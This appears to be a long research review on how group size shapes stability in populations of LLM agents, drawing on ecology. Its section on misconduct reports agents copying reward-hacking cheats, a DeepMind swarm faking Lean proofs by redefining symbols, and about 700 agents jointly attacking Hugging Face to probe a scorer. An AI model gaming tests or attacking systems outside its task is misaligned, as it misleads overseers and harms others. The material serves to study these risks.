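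An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 memories, including an empty one. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities in place of the model to simulate populations of 2 to about 10,000 agents. The results closely matched smaller runs with the models themselves. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words that tend to reveal social bias.

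Larger populations ended with the same word more consistently across runs. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

To explain this, Flint and colleagues derived the mean-field limit, which describes a population so large that chance averages out. Write xₖ for the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) for the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

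rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ·Pₖ(i, j).

The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the sum adds those that acquire memory k. The number of agents does not appear in the equation, so group size matters only through chance. If 10 agents choose between two words at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from 50% by 16 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it differs by half a point. Early random choices can therefore push a small group towards either word, while a large group follows the equation and reaches the same outcome every time.

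The eigenvalues at full agreement don't depend on population size either. For GPT-4o, the largest is −0.62 when all agents say "White" and −0.92 when all say "African", so both conventions are locally stable. New populations reach "African" because they start in its basin of attraction, the set of states that lead to it. For Llama, agreement on "White" is unstable, with an eigenvalue of +0.43.

A predictable outcome can still be biased, and tests of a single agent may not reveal the bias. A Llama agent with an empty memory prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his", although the individual agents start with almost identical preferences. The difference arises from how agents respond to past encounters. For example, if agents initially choose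 words A and B equally often, but choose A 60% of the time after a mismatch, the population will drift towards A.

Two word pairs were exceptions. Large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more", because both conventions are unstable, with eigenvalues of 0.21 and 0.17. They also kept using both "old" and "young". Small groups did agree on these words, probably because a lucky run of matches was enough to end the simulation.

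### When each agent's choice matters less

Agents in the naming game all benefit from agreeing, but in a social dilemma each agent gains by doing what harms the group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies such dilemmas. The researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that were either collective or selfish, then had the same models turn each strategy into code. The resulting 9,216 programs could play in large groups without further calls to the models.

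The strategies played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group equally splits double the total contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a shared stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, who played in random groups of 4 or 64 in each generation. Each user then compared scores with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had scored higher. The table shows averages at the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 100% for the best possible total score and 0% for the worst.

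| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. A group that contributes can score lower than one that doesn't because contributions are wasted if they miss the threshold, and the worst result comes when they fall just short of it.

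Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation does better in small groups because their membership varies more from group to group. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four contains only collective users, and others imitate these users because they score highly. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish users, who outscore the collective users in the same group.

Apart from the problem of imitation, Gemini's strategies did worse in larger groups. In groups of four, they managed the common pool well whatever the mixture of attitudes, but in groups of 64 they reached only half the possible welfare, even when every strategy was collective. The collective strategies of Claude and GPT did well at all sizes up to 256.

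The imitation experiment kept the total number of users at 512 and varied how many others each agent played with at once. This also changed the incentives. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.5 to 0.97. In the collective risk game, if each of the others contributes with a probability of one half, one agent's contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of 4 and 10% in a group of 64. This loss of influence is realistic for many shared resources, but the experiment can't show whether large groups would still do badly if each agent's choice mattered as much as in a small group.

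### Discussions that get worse, then look steadier

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how well one to eight copies of a model answered questions together. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent gave the group's answer. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy generally fell as agents joined. With models ten times larger, it usually rose to a peak and then fell. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on logical reasoning was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

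More agents also produce a longer conversation, which might cause the decline by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless text so that groups of every size read the same amount. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. Li and colleagues concluded that coordination overhead, not just the longer conversation, caused the decline.

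This evidence is weak. Each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall between four and eight agents is four answers out of 51, which could be chance. The filler also contained no arguments, so larger groups still had more real disagreement to resolve. A second test, which organised the debate differently, showed a sharper drop, with Llama 3.1 70B's algebra score falling from 75% with five agents to 50% with six.

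Answers also varied more between repeated runs as the group grew, but beyond some size they varied less. Li and colleagues call this "pseudo-stability" and attribute it to consistent failure. That explanation is mathematically plausible. If a group is right with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%.

However, consistent failure does not explain the philosophy results, where the accuracy of the Llama groups fell at first and then partly recovered with eight agents. Most agents kept repeating the correct answer, which the model already favoured, and they outnumbered those that had introduced confusion. Three runs per setting are also too few to measure variation well.

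*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a larger comparison, found little effect of group size on the average final score. Groups of three and five agents discussed a logic puzzle and scored 0.789 and 0.798 respectively, a difference that chance could explain. Agents that began with a wrong answer corrected themselves more often in the larger groups.

The gains are this small partly because copies of one model make similar mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula that uses a small trial to estimate how much independent evidence each added agent contributes. The total independent evidence reaches a fixed limit in some teams and keeps growing in others.

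### Populations that jump instead of adjusting

The operator of a population of agents can correct it with small changes to incentives only if the agents respond gradually. Qian (2026) tested whether they do in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, using 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents, and published the predictions and pass marks before the runs.

The agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a row, numbered 0 to 15. One reward rose by g per position up to position 12, where it reached 12g, and then fell. A separate bonus, γ, was available only at position 0, where the operator wanted the agents to be. Agents also earned a small amount for choosing the same position as their neighbours. The theory predicted that

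average distance from position 0 ∝ V·g/γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stays the same, doubling the bonus should halve the distance.

The formula applies only if the agents stay spread out, with V at least 5.31. Random scatter would give a V of 21.25. Across 72 runs, the highest V was 4.85 and the median was 0, because the agents gathered in one place. In the three settings where the bonus exceeded 12g, all 20 agents went to position 0 in every run. Where 12g was larger, they usually gathered at or near position 12. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near position 12 and one near position 0, though the conditions were identical.

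The conditions the formula requires never arose, so Qian neither confirmed nor refuted it. Two earlier tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model also found no gradual response. In one, the response was too weak to detect, and in the other, the agents scattered as if at random.

Qian also preregistered a comparison of small changes to the two rewards. The formal result was inconclusive because the noise threshold could be calculated only if the agents stayed spread out. Starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, raising the bonus by 0.5 did not move the agents to position 0. Lowering g by 0.5 reduced the competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4, and all the agents moved to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian's interpretation, which was not preregistered, is that interventions either switch such a population to another state or do nothing.

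The result is less surprising because the agents could see all the payoffs, and anyone who simply picks the best-paid position will jump when another starts to pay more. In the learning models, agents with a very low exploration rate would do the same. Qian also kept the number of agents at 20 in these runs, so the experiment does not show that larger populations respond more abruptly. It does show that local stability is a limited guide, since a population can recover from every small push and still jump to a distant state when incentives change slightly.

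In a separate part of the study, agents bet against one another on a hidden fact. Three agents saw the same clue through sensors that were right 100%, 90% and 75% of the time. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. Such a market can be stable in the sense that it settles, even though not all its members survive.

### What else grew with the group

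The effect of size depends on which kind of stability a researcher measures, and in most of these experiments something else changed along with size.

| Sense of "stable" | Experiment | Result in larger groups | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns after a small push | De Marzo and colleagues | For some models, the even split became stable, which prevented agreement | Each agent read more opinions in a longer prompt |
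| Returns after a small push | Flint and colleagues | Size did not affect the eigenvalues, but outcomes became more predictable | Nothing for the individual agent, which still met one partner at a time |
| The group or its members survive | De Marzo and colleagues | A group of 150 split into smaller ones | Each agent read more opinions in a longer prompt |
| Strategies stop changing | Willis and colleagues | Attitudes settled, but mostly on selfishness | Each agent had less influence on the result |
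| Output stays steady | Li and colleagues | Answers varied more at first, then less | Each agent read more arguments |
| Errors die out | *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* | More of the agents that began wrong corrected themselves | Discussions took more steps |

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied how many contacts agents had while keeping the population at 1,000 agents, all running on a small Mistral model. Each agent's prompt stated how many of its contacts had shared a political post, and the agent then decided whether to share it too. Because the prompt gave a count, agents with more contacts did not have to read a longer list.

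When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts who have shared a post therefore does not by itself determine how likely an agent is to share it, contrary to what Banerjee and Moghaddas assumed in their simulation.

An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had shared it, while an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. Each contact had less influence on an agent with more contacts, but that agent still needed a smaller proportion of its contacts to share the post first. If this holds for other models, posts will spread more easily in populations where agents gain contacts as the population grows.

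## Does misconduct spread further in a larger population?

A larger population is more likely to contain an agent that finds a way to cheat. How far the cheating then spreads depends mainly on how many other agents see it, and that number does not necessarily grow with the population.

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The first cheat is a perturbation, which can die out or multiply. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares how often agents misbehave unprompted with how often they continue another agent's misconduct. Each model attempted 20 ordinary tasks once and took a harmful action on at most one (5%), so the test can't measure rarer misconduct. When agents inherited a task from a predecessor that was about to do something prohibited, they went through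 with it 40% to 95% of the time. The researchers planted this misconduct themselves and did not show it passing along a chain of agents.

### The first discovery

If each of M agents independently finds an exploit with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each agent independently has a 0.001 probability of discovering how to cheat, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 10 agents, 10% for 100 and 70% for 1,200. But among 1,200 agents, only 1.2 are expected to do so, and independent discovery alone keeps the expected share of cheaters at about 0.1%, however large the population is.

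Wu and colleagues warn that agents with the same prompts or underlying model do not fail independently. Suppose that 1% of tasks contain a flaw and that each agent working on a flawed task has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. Each agent's overall chance is still 0.001. But if all 1,200 agents work on the same task, the chance that any of them finds a flaw is 1%, because there is usually none to find. When there is one, about 120 agents find it. Simultaneous cheating by many agents therefore does not prove that they copied one another.

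### When cheats crowd out honest work

Coding agents often use earlier solutions as examples, which gives a cheat a way to spread. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when it does. Suppose that a small share x of accepted solutions are cheats and that each agent reads k accepted solutions before it writes its own. The chance that it reads one cheat is about kx. Write θ for the probability that an agent then cheats successfully, and u for the probability that an agent that has seen no cheat solves the task honestly. For every u honest solutions, there are about kxθ new cheats, so

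next x ≈ (kθ/u)·x.

Cheating grows if the factor kθ/u is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.63 on an easy task where u is 0.8, so cheating fades. On a hard task where u is 0.3, the factor is 1.7 and cheating grows. Honest solutions counteract cheating by diluting it. Population size does not appear in the factor, just as it did not appear in the model of false claims when each agent had a fixed number of neighbours.

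The formula assumes that agents pick their examples at random and never invent the cheat themselves. It also needs a value of θ for each model, and these values vary widely. Hu and colleagues trained small models until they cheated, then showed their solutions to other models. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 copied it 0.4% of the time. But GPT-5.5 cheated in 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could revise its code using the error messages.

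On hard tasks, some cheats persisted through a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. The links therefore strengthened as the cheat spread. May's model keeps links fixed, so it would not capture a cheat that starts below the threshold and later rises above it.

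### What agents do after seeing a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

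Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats, to isolate the effect of exposure.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
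|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had most of the effect. If each further cheat had independently persuaded as many of the remaining agents as the first, GPT-5.6 Terra would have reached 89% with three cheats. This differs from the S-shaped response to claims about the weather, where a single peer often had little influence. It also makes an honest population easier to disrupt, because the first cheater does not need allies. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

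At first, being in a team appeared to encourage cheating by itself. In the first round, before there was any work to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence that only the teams had received, which said that any code that passed the tests they could see would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who worked without it.

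### One planted cheater among 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of unplanted agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

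The planted cheater cannot have started all of this, because it had only six neighbours and 11% of the 191 agents that were free to choose is about 21. Vaid found a likely cause in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Repeated failure seems to have given many agents the same reason to cheat, and copying added to the cheating. The comparison between 44% and 2% may therefore overstate the effect of copying, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. The planted records are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating.

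Everything also depended on the task. Some of the networks worked on a second problem, and there all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid tested team size separately, and it made almost no difference when agents had nothing to copy. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. Vaid did not compare how far a cheat spreads in networks of different sizes.

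In half of the designs, the arrangement of links suggests that such a comparison might find about the same share of cheaters in small and large networks. These designs placed the agents on a grid where an agent's neighbours were often linked to each other. On this grid, cheating that spreads from one agent by one link per round can reach at most 60 others in four rounds. Including the first cheater, that is 24% of a network of 256 but only 0.6% of a network of 10,000. However, a larger network would also contain more agents that start cheating independently, roughly in proportion to its size, which would keep the overall share about the same.

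### A cheat in a shared library

The result changes if every agent can see everyone's work. Suppose 1% of agents cheat. An agent with six contacts has a 6% chance of seeing at least one cheat, while an agent that reads the work of 255 others has a 92% chance. With a shared library, a larger population has more agents that cheat first, and more agents see each one's work.

Researchers at Google DeepMind saw a cheat spread among 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They could exchange messages, and the system put every accepted proof into a library that all the agents could study. In just under an hour, they solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then discovered that it could make a conjecture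 trivially true by redefining its symbols. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Only 14% of the agents cheated: 9% dismissed the rule from the start, and 5% refused at first but gave in later. Another 62% never noticed the cheating, even though the library was open to everyone. The few cheaters were enough to take every remaining problem because each problem closed to other agents once one had submitted an accepted proof. This also put pressure on honest agents, which were running out of problems to solve.

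The remaining 24% objected. One agent examined the library and told three others that the proofs were fake. Another confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others called for a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. None of them could remove a proof or reopen a problem. Nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards.

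The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but all 100 agents ran on one model and faced the same flawed grader. We can't tell from this case how much of the cheating came from a shared tendency, or whether a swarm of ten would have behaved differently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case happened outside a controlled experiment, on the message board of July 2026. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR examined the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% joined. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed that an attack method worked.

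METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-one wanted to help other agents. AI agents classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

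Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued because its own task seemed impossible and it saw "peers doing it". METR found one agent that refused to take part at all and none that alerted a human.

The agents on the board were not typical, so the 90% joining rate is weaker evidence of contagion than it appears. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. METR's findings support this. The agents that began looking had usually received a task that was impossible by mistake, and the board's users were at most about 6% of all the agents launched. About 95% of the agents involved also ran on the same internal model. The sudden rise in participation is good evidence that agents responded to what others posted, but there was no similar group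 without a board to compare them with.

Being in a group also let the agents do things that none could do alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't find out how the scorer handles it. Some agents set up automatic messages on the board that would report this to the others after they stopped running. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The chance of a first discovery and the number of links don't account for this effect of group size.

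The agents did not return to acceptable behaviour on their own. Activity fell sharply when many of them stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face later blocked the rest.

### Whether warnings and rejections help

Warnings worked well in Vaid's experiments if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After one honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat marked as accepted. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Those honest agents made up a quarter of each network, about the same share as the objectors in DeepMind's swarm. The outcomes probably differed partly because the swarm's library had already accepted the fraudulent proofs.

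Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat loses its approval but stays in the record, where other agents can still see a method that works.

Handing the work to a new agent with only its predecessor's notes reduced the spread of cheating more. Agents that stayed in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. With a new agent, the gap narrowed to 39% compared with 32%.

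Other kinds of misconduct may spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs in one member of a six-agent coding team and let it try to convert the others. Harmful beliefs, such as that AI should dominate humans, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. A short warning in an agent's initial instructions made it almost immune to conversion. Cheating plausibly spreads more easily than these beliefs because it gets an agent past a test that honest work cannot pass, while a belief about whales doesn't help it finish its task.

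## Does mutual benefit steady a population or unsettle it?

Mutual benefit makes a large population less stable if the help each member receives keeps growing with its number of partners, but it can make the population more stable if that help levels off. Ecologists call an interaction mutualism when each side's growth promotes the other's, as when bees feed on flowers and pollinate them. But a decline on one side also harms the other. If the bees decline, the flowers set less seed, and the next generation of bees finds less food.

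### Why help adds up

Suppose that every species in a mutualistic community is the same small distance x above its fixed point. Each species has about (S − 1)C partners, and each partner pushes it up by m·x, where m is the average effect of one partner on another. Self-regulation pulls it back by d·x. Every species therefore gets about the same net push, so the shared rise keeps its shape and grows or shrinks at the rate

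λ ≈ −d + (S − 1)C·m.

The partners' combined push is the extra eigenvalue that a positive average creates. When links have random signs, m is zero and the pushes mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with √(SC). Under mutualism none of the pushes cancel. With C = 0.1 and m = 0.4, their combined effect rises from 4 with 101 species to 16 with 401, while the effect of random links only doubles.

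As in the model of false claims, the number of partners each member has matters more than the size of the population. If each member keeps k partners however large the population grows, the shared rise fades when k·m is below d.

### How the type of relationship changes the limit

Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how May's limit changes when pairs of species have a definite relationship. They drew effect sizes from the same bell curve in every case and changed only the signs. Here σ is the square root of the average squared effect, and the average effect size is σ√(2/π), about 0.8σ.

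The table applies their criteria to σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1. For competition, it uses Chen and colleagues' version for communities where many links are absent.

| Relationship | Stable when | Limit on S if d = 1 | Self-regulation that 1,000 species need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d | 26 | 40 |
| Mixture of mutualistic and competitive pairs | σ√(SC)·(1 + 2/π) < d | 14 | 8.2 |
| Competition | about 1.56σ√(SC) + 0.08σ < d | 15 | 7.8 |
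| Random signs | σ√(SC) < d | 40 | 5 |
| Predator and prey | σ√(SC)·(1 − 2/π) < d | 303 | 1.8 |

Mutualism comes last for 1,000 species but not at d = 1, because the communities at those limits are still small. By these formulas, it becomes less stable than the mixture once each species has more than about four partners. The figure of 26 is also too high, because it counts only the shared rise. Pairs with matching signs also spread out the other eigenvalues, and in such a sparse community these would reach zero at about 18 species.

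Simulations of a denser community gave the expected order. With σ = 0.2, C = 0.25 and d = 1, Allesina and Tang found the largest size at which at least half of 1,000 random communities were stable. That size was 23 species for mutualism, 28 for the mixture, 33 for competition, 72 for random signs and 482 for predators and prey.

Predator-prey communities are so stable because the two species' effects on each other have opposite signs, so a disturbance comes back reversed, as it did for the follower and the undercutter. The two effects have a correlation of −2/π, or about −0.64, which turns the disc of eigenvalues into an ellipse 64% narrower and 64% taller. The narrower ellipse lets the community stay stable with 7.6 times as many species as one with random signs, and the extra height makes oscillations faster. A negative payoff correlation helped learning agents settle in the same way.

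Pairs with matching signs do the opposite, whether both sides gain or both lose. A competitor that becomes more common suppresses its rival, which relieves the pressure on the first and lets it grow further. But when all the species become more common together, the rise fades quickly under competition because each species holds the others back. Competition therefore does not produce the eigenvalue that grows in proportion to SC.

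The advantage of opposed effects depends on timing. If members respond only to one another's previous moves, stability depends on the spectral radius. The tall ellipse for predators and prey is then as destabilising as the wide ellipse for the mixture, and both systems have a limit of about 14 members in the table's example. Chen and colleagues also report that longer delays between a change and the response to it tend to destabilise large systems.

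Allesina and Tang's formulas also help explain why ecologists disagree about weak links. If a community has more weak links and a few stronger ones, with σ unchanged, the average effect falls. This slows the shared rise in a mutualistic community, but in a food web it weakens the opposed pairs that were damping disturbances, which makes the web less stable.

### Why some mutualistic networks do better with more species

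Networks of plants and pollinators are usually nested, meaning specialists tend to interact with a subset of the generalists' partners. A bee that visits only two kinds of flower, for example, usually visits kinds that many other bees visit too.

In *Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks*, Thébault and Fontaine (2010) simulated 7,200 networks, some of mutualists and others of plants and the animals that eat them. They measured persistence, the share of species that survived until the community settled, and resilience, the speed at which the community recovered from a disturbance. More species and more links improved both measures in mutualistic networks and worsened both in feeding networks.

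Nestedness made mutualistic communities recover faster but had almost no direct effect on how many species survived. Extra links helped more species survive, mostly by making the networks less divided into separate groups.

Thébault and Fontaine then compared 34 real pollination networks with 23 networks of plant-eating animals. The pollination networks were more nested, even after allowing for their greater share of possible links. That fits the prediction, but it doesn't prove that nested networks lasted longer than others. Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Nestedness in complex networks*, warn against assuming that a beneficial structure was selected for its benefits. They describe simple models in which nestedness arises without any selection for stability, as species split into new ones that inherit some of their partners.

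Allesina and Tang found that nesting made mutualism slightly less stable. In simulations with σ = 0.2, the stability limit fell from 24 species to 20 when they nested a network of two groups, such as plants and pollinators. Nesting concentrates links on a few generalists, which then affect other species, and are affected by them, more than average. However, they gave generalists and specialists links of the same average strength, and they note that generalists in nature typically have weaker links to each partner.

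Different definitions can't fully explain the disagreement about mutualism, because resilience also concerns the return to a fixed point after a disturbance. The models differ more in what they hold constant. Allesina and Tang directly set the strength of the links near the fixed point. Thébault and Fontaine simulated the populations, so abundances could change and species could die out before the community reached a fixed point.

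### Benefits that level off

A bee can visit only a limited number of flowers in a day, so more flowers eventually stop helping it. The models that Mariani and colleagues review represent this limit with a "handling time", which caps the total benefit a species can get from its partners.

A simple example shows how much the cap matters. Suppose that every species would settle at an abundance of 1 by itself and that all species help one another:

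rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ·(1 − xᵢ + B),

where xᵢ is the abundance of species i and B is the benefit from the others. Let B first be 0.05 times the others' total abundance. Each species then settles at an abundance of 2 if there are 11 species and 20 if there are 20. With 21 or more there is no fixed point, and all the populations grow without limit.

Now let

B = Y/(20 + Y),

where Y is the others' total abundance. The first unit of help is still worth about 0.05, but the total benefit can never exceed 1. A fixed point exists for any number of species, and the eigenvalue for a shared rise is

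λ = −1 − B².

This is −1.17 with 11 species and −1.82 with 101, so the larger community recovers faster. All the other patterns fade too. As species are added, each one gets closer to the maximum benefit, so a further rise in its partners' numbers affects it less.

Links can also weaken because each species divides its effort among its partners. Michio Kondoh and Akihiko Mougi reported in 2012 that communities with both mutualistic and feeding relationships could become more stable as they gained species and links. In *Diversity of interaction types and community stability*, Kondoh and Mougi (2014) present this line of work as a way to explain how complex natural communities survive.

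Suweis and Grilli (2013), in *Effects of Mixing Interaction Types on Ecological Community Stability*, argue that the effect comes from how the model rescales interaction strengths and has nothing to do with mixing relationships. If a species divides a fixed amount of help among its partners, extra partners no longer strengthen the shared rise, as with the agents that had a fixed budget of exposures. Real species may well divide their effort this way, in which case added links would still do less harm than May's formula predicts.

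### Cooperation among gut microbes

The human gut contains many species of microbe that could help one another, and communities there stay stable for long periods. Coyte and colleagues (2015) argue in *The ecology of the microbiome* that cooperative networks of microbes can be efficient but are often unstable. They argue that a person can benefit when microbes compete, because competition dampens the positive feedback between cooperators.

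Under Allesina and Tang's formulas, a community of 100 mutualist species with the values in the first table needs self-regulation of about 4 to be stable. If half the pairs compete instead, the average effect is zero, so the shared rise no longer grows with the number of partners and the requirement falls to about 2.6. Making the remaining pairs compete too lowers it only to 2.5, because most of the reduction came from removing the positive average.

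Coyte and colleagues suggest that the host also limits feedback by suppressing microbes with its immune system, separating them in space within the gut, and feeding some of them directly. Food from the host makes a microbe less dependent on its partners, so a partner's decline harms it less. The researchers report recent data that support their main predictions.

The research on mutualism uses several senses of stability:

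| Source | What counts as stable | Effect of mutualism or its structure |
|---|---|---|
| Allesina and Tang | The community returns after a small push | Mutualism is the least stable relationship in large communities |
| Coyte and colleagues | The community returns after a small push | Cooperation is often unstable, and competition can dampen it |
| Thébault and Fontaine | More species survive; the community recovers faster | More mutualists and links improve both |
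| Rohr and colleagues (2014) | All species can coexist under a wider range of conditions | Nested networks widen the range |

Rohr and colleagues found that this range was widest when mutualism was as strong as possible without making the community unstable. A network can therefore tolerate many different growing conditions and still be close to the point where small disturbances grow. *Reinterpreting the relationship between number of species and number of links* analyzed 435 real networks and found a trade-off between local stability and robustness, which is how well a community withstands the loss of species. The trade-off was stronger in mutualistic networks than in feeding networks.

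### Two agents that encourage each other

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It gave away too much, so for the second phase Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. However, Cash, the chief executive, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both meant giving up all the revenue. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash.

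The agents also sometimes chatted all night. In one exchange, they congratulated each other in ever grander terms until they were writing about "eternal transcendence". Each message led to a more enthusiastic reply. This escalation resembles the runaway prices of the two agents with strong positive links.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the link between the agents caused the spiral. Anthropic published no comparison with an agent writing to itself, and it likens the exchange to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already described in Claude models. A tendency both agents shared could have started the drift, and their replies to each other could have strengthened it.

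The two agents also failed to check each other's work. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. A second agent that misses the same problems as the first adds little self-regulation.

Anthropic eventually stopped the late-night conversations with firmer instructions. It also had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise while Claudius sold food and drinks. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work. The two agents could contribute to the same business without constantly responding to each other's judgements.

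Cooperation, in the everyday sense, means that members do better together than apart. Mutual reinforcement means that a change in one member promotes the same change in another, whether the change is good or bad. Claudius and Cash reinforced each other without much benefit to the shop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they harmed others by doing so.

If nobody in a population cooperates, anyone who wants cooperation to spread needs that state to be easy to upset.

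### How many algorithmic agents best support cooperation?

In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) studied how bots could help cooperation spread among people. Their model places people and bots at random on a network. Each person either cooperates, which costs c and gives a neighbour a benefit b, or defects and gives nothing. From time to time, a person copies a neighbour, favouring those who have done well. The bots follow a fixed rule and never copy anyone.

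Some bots are neutral and give their neighbours nothing. Others follow tit for tat, so they cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. When the costs are too high for cooperation to win without help, tit-for-tat bots tip the balance once their share of the network exceeds

(kc/b − 1)/(k − 1),

where k is the number of neighbours. For neutral bots the required share is this number divided by c/b.

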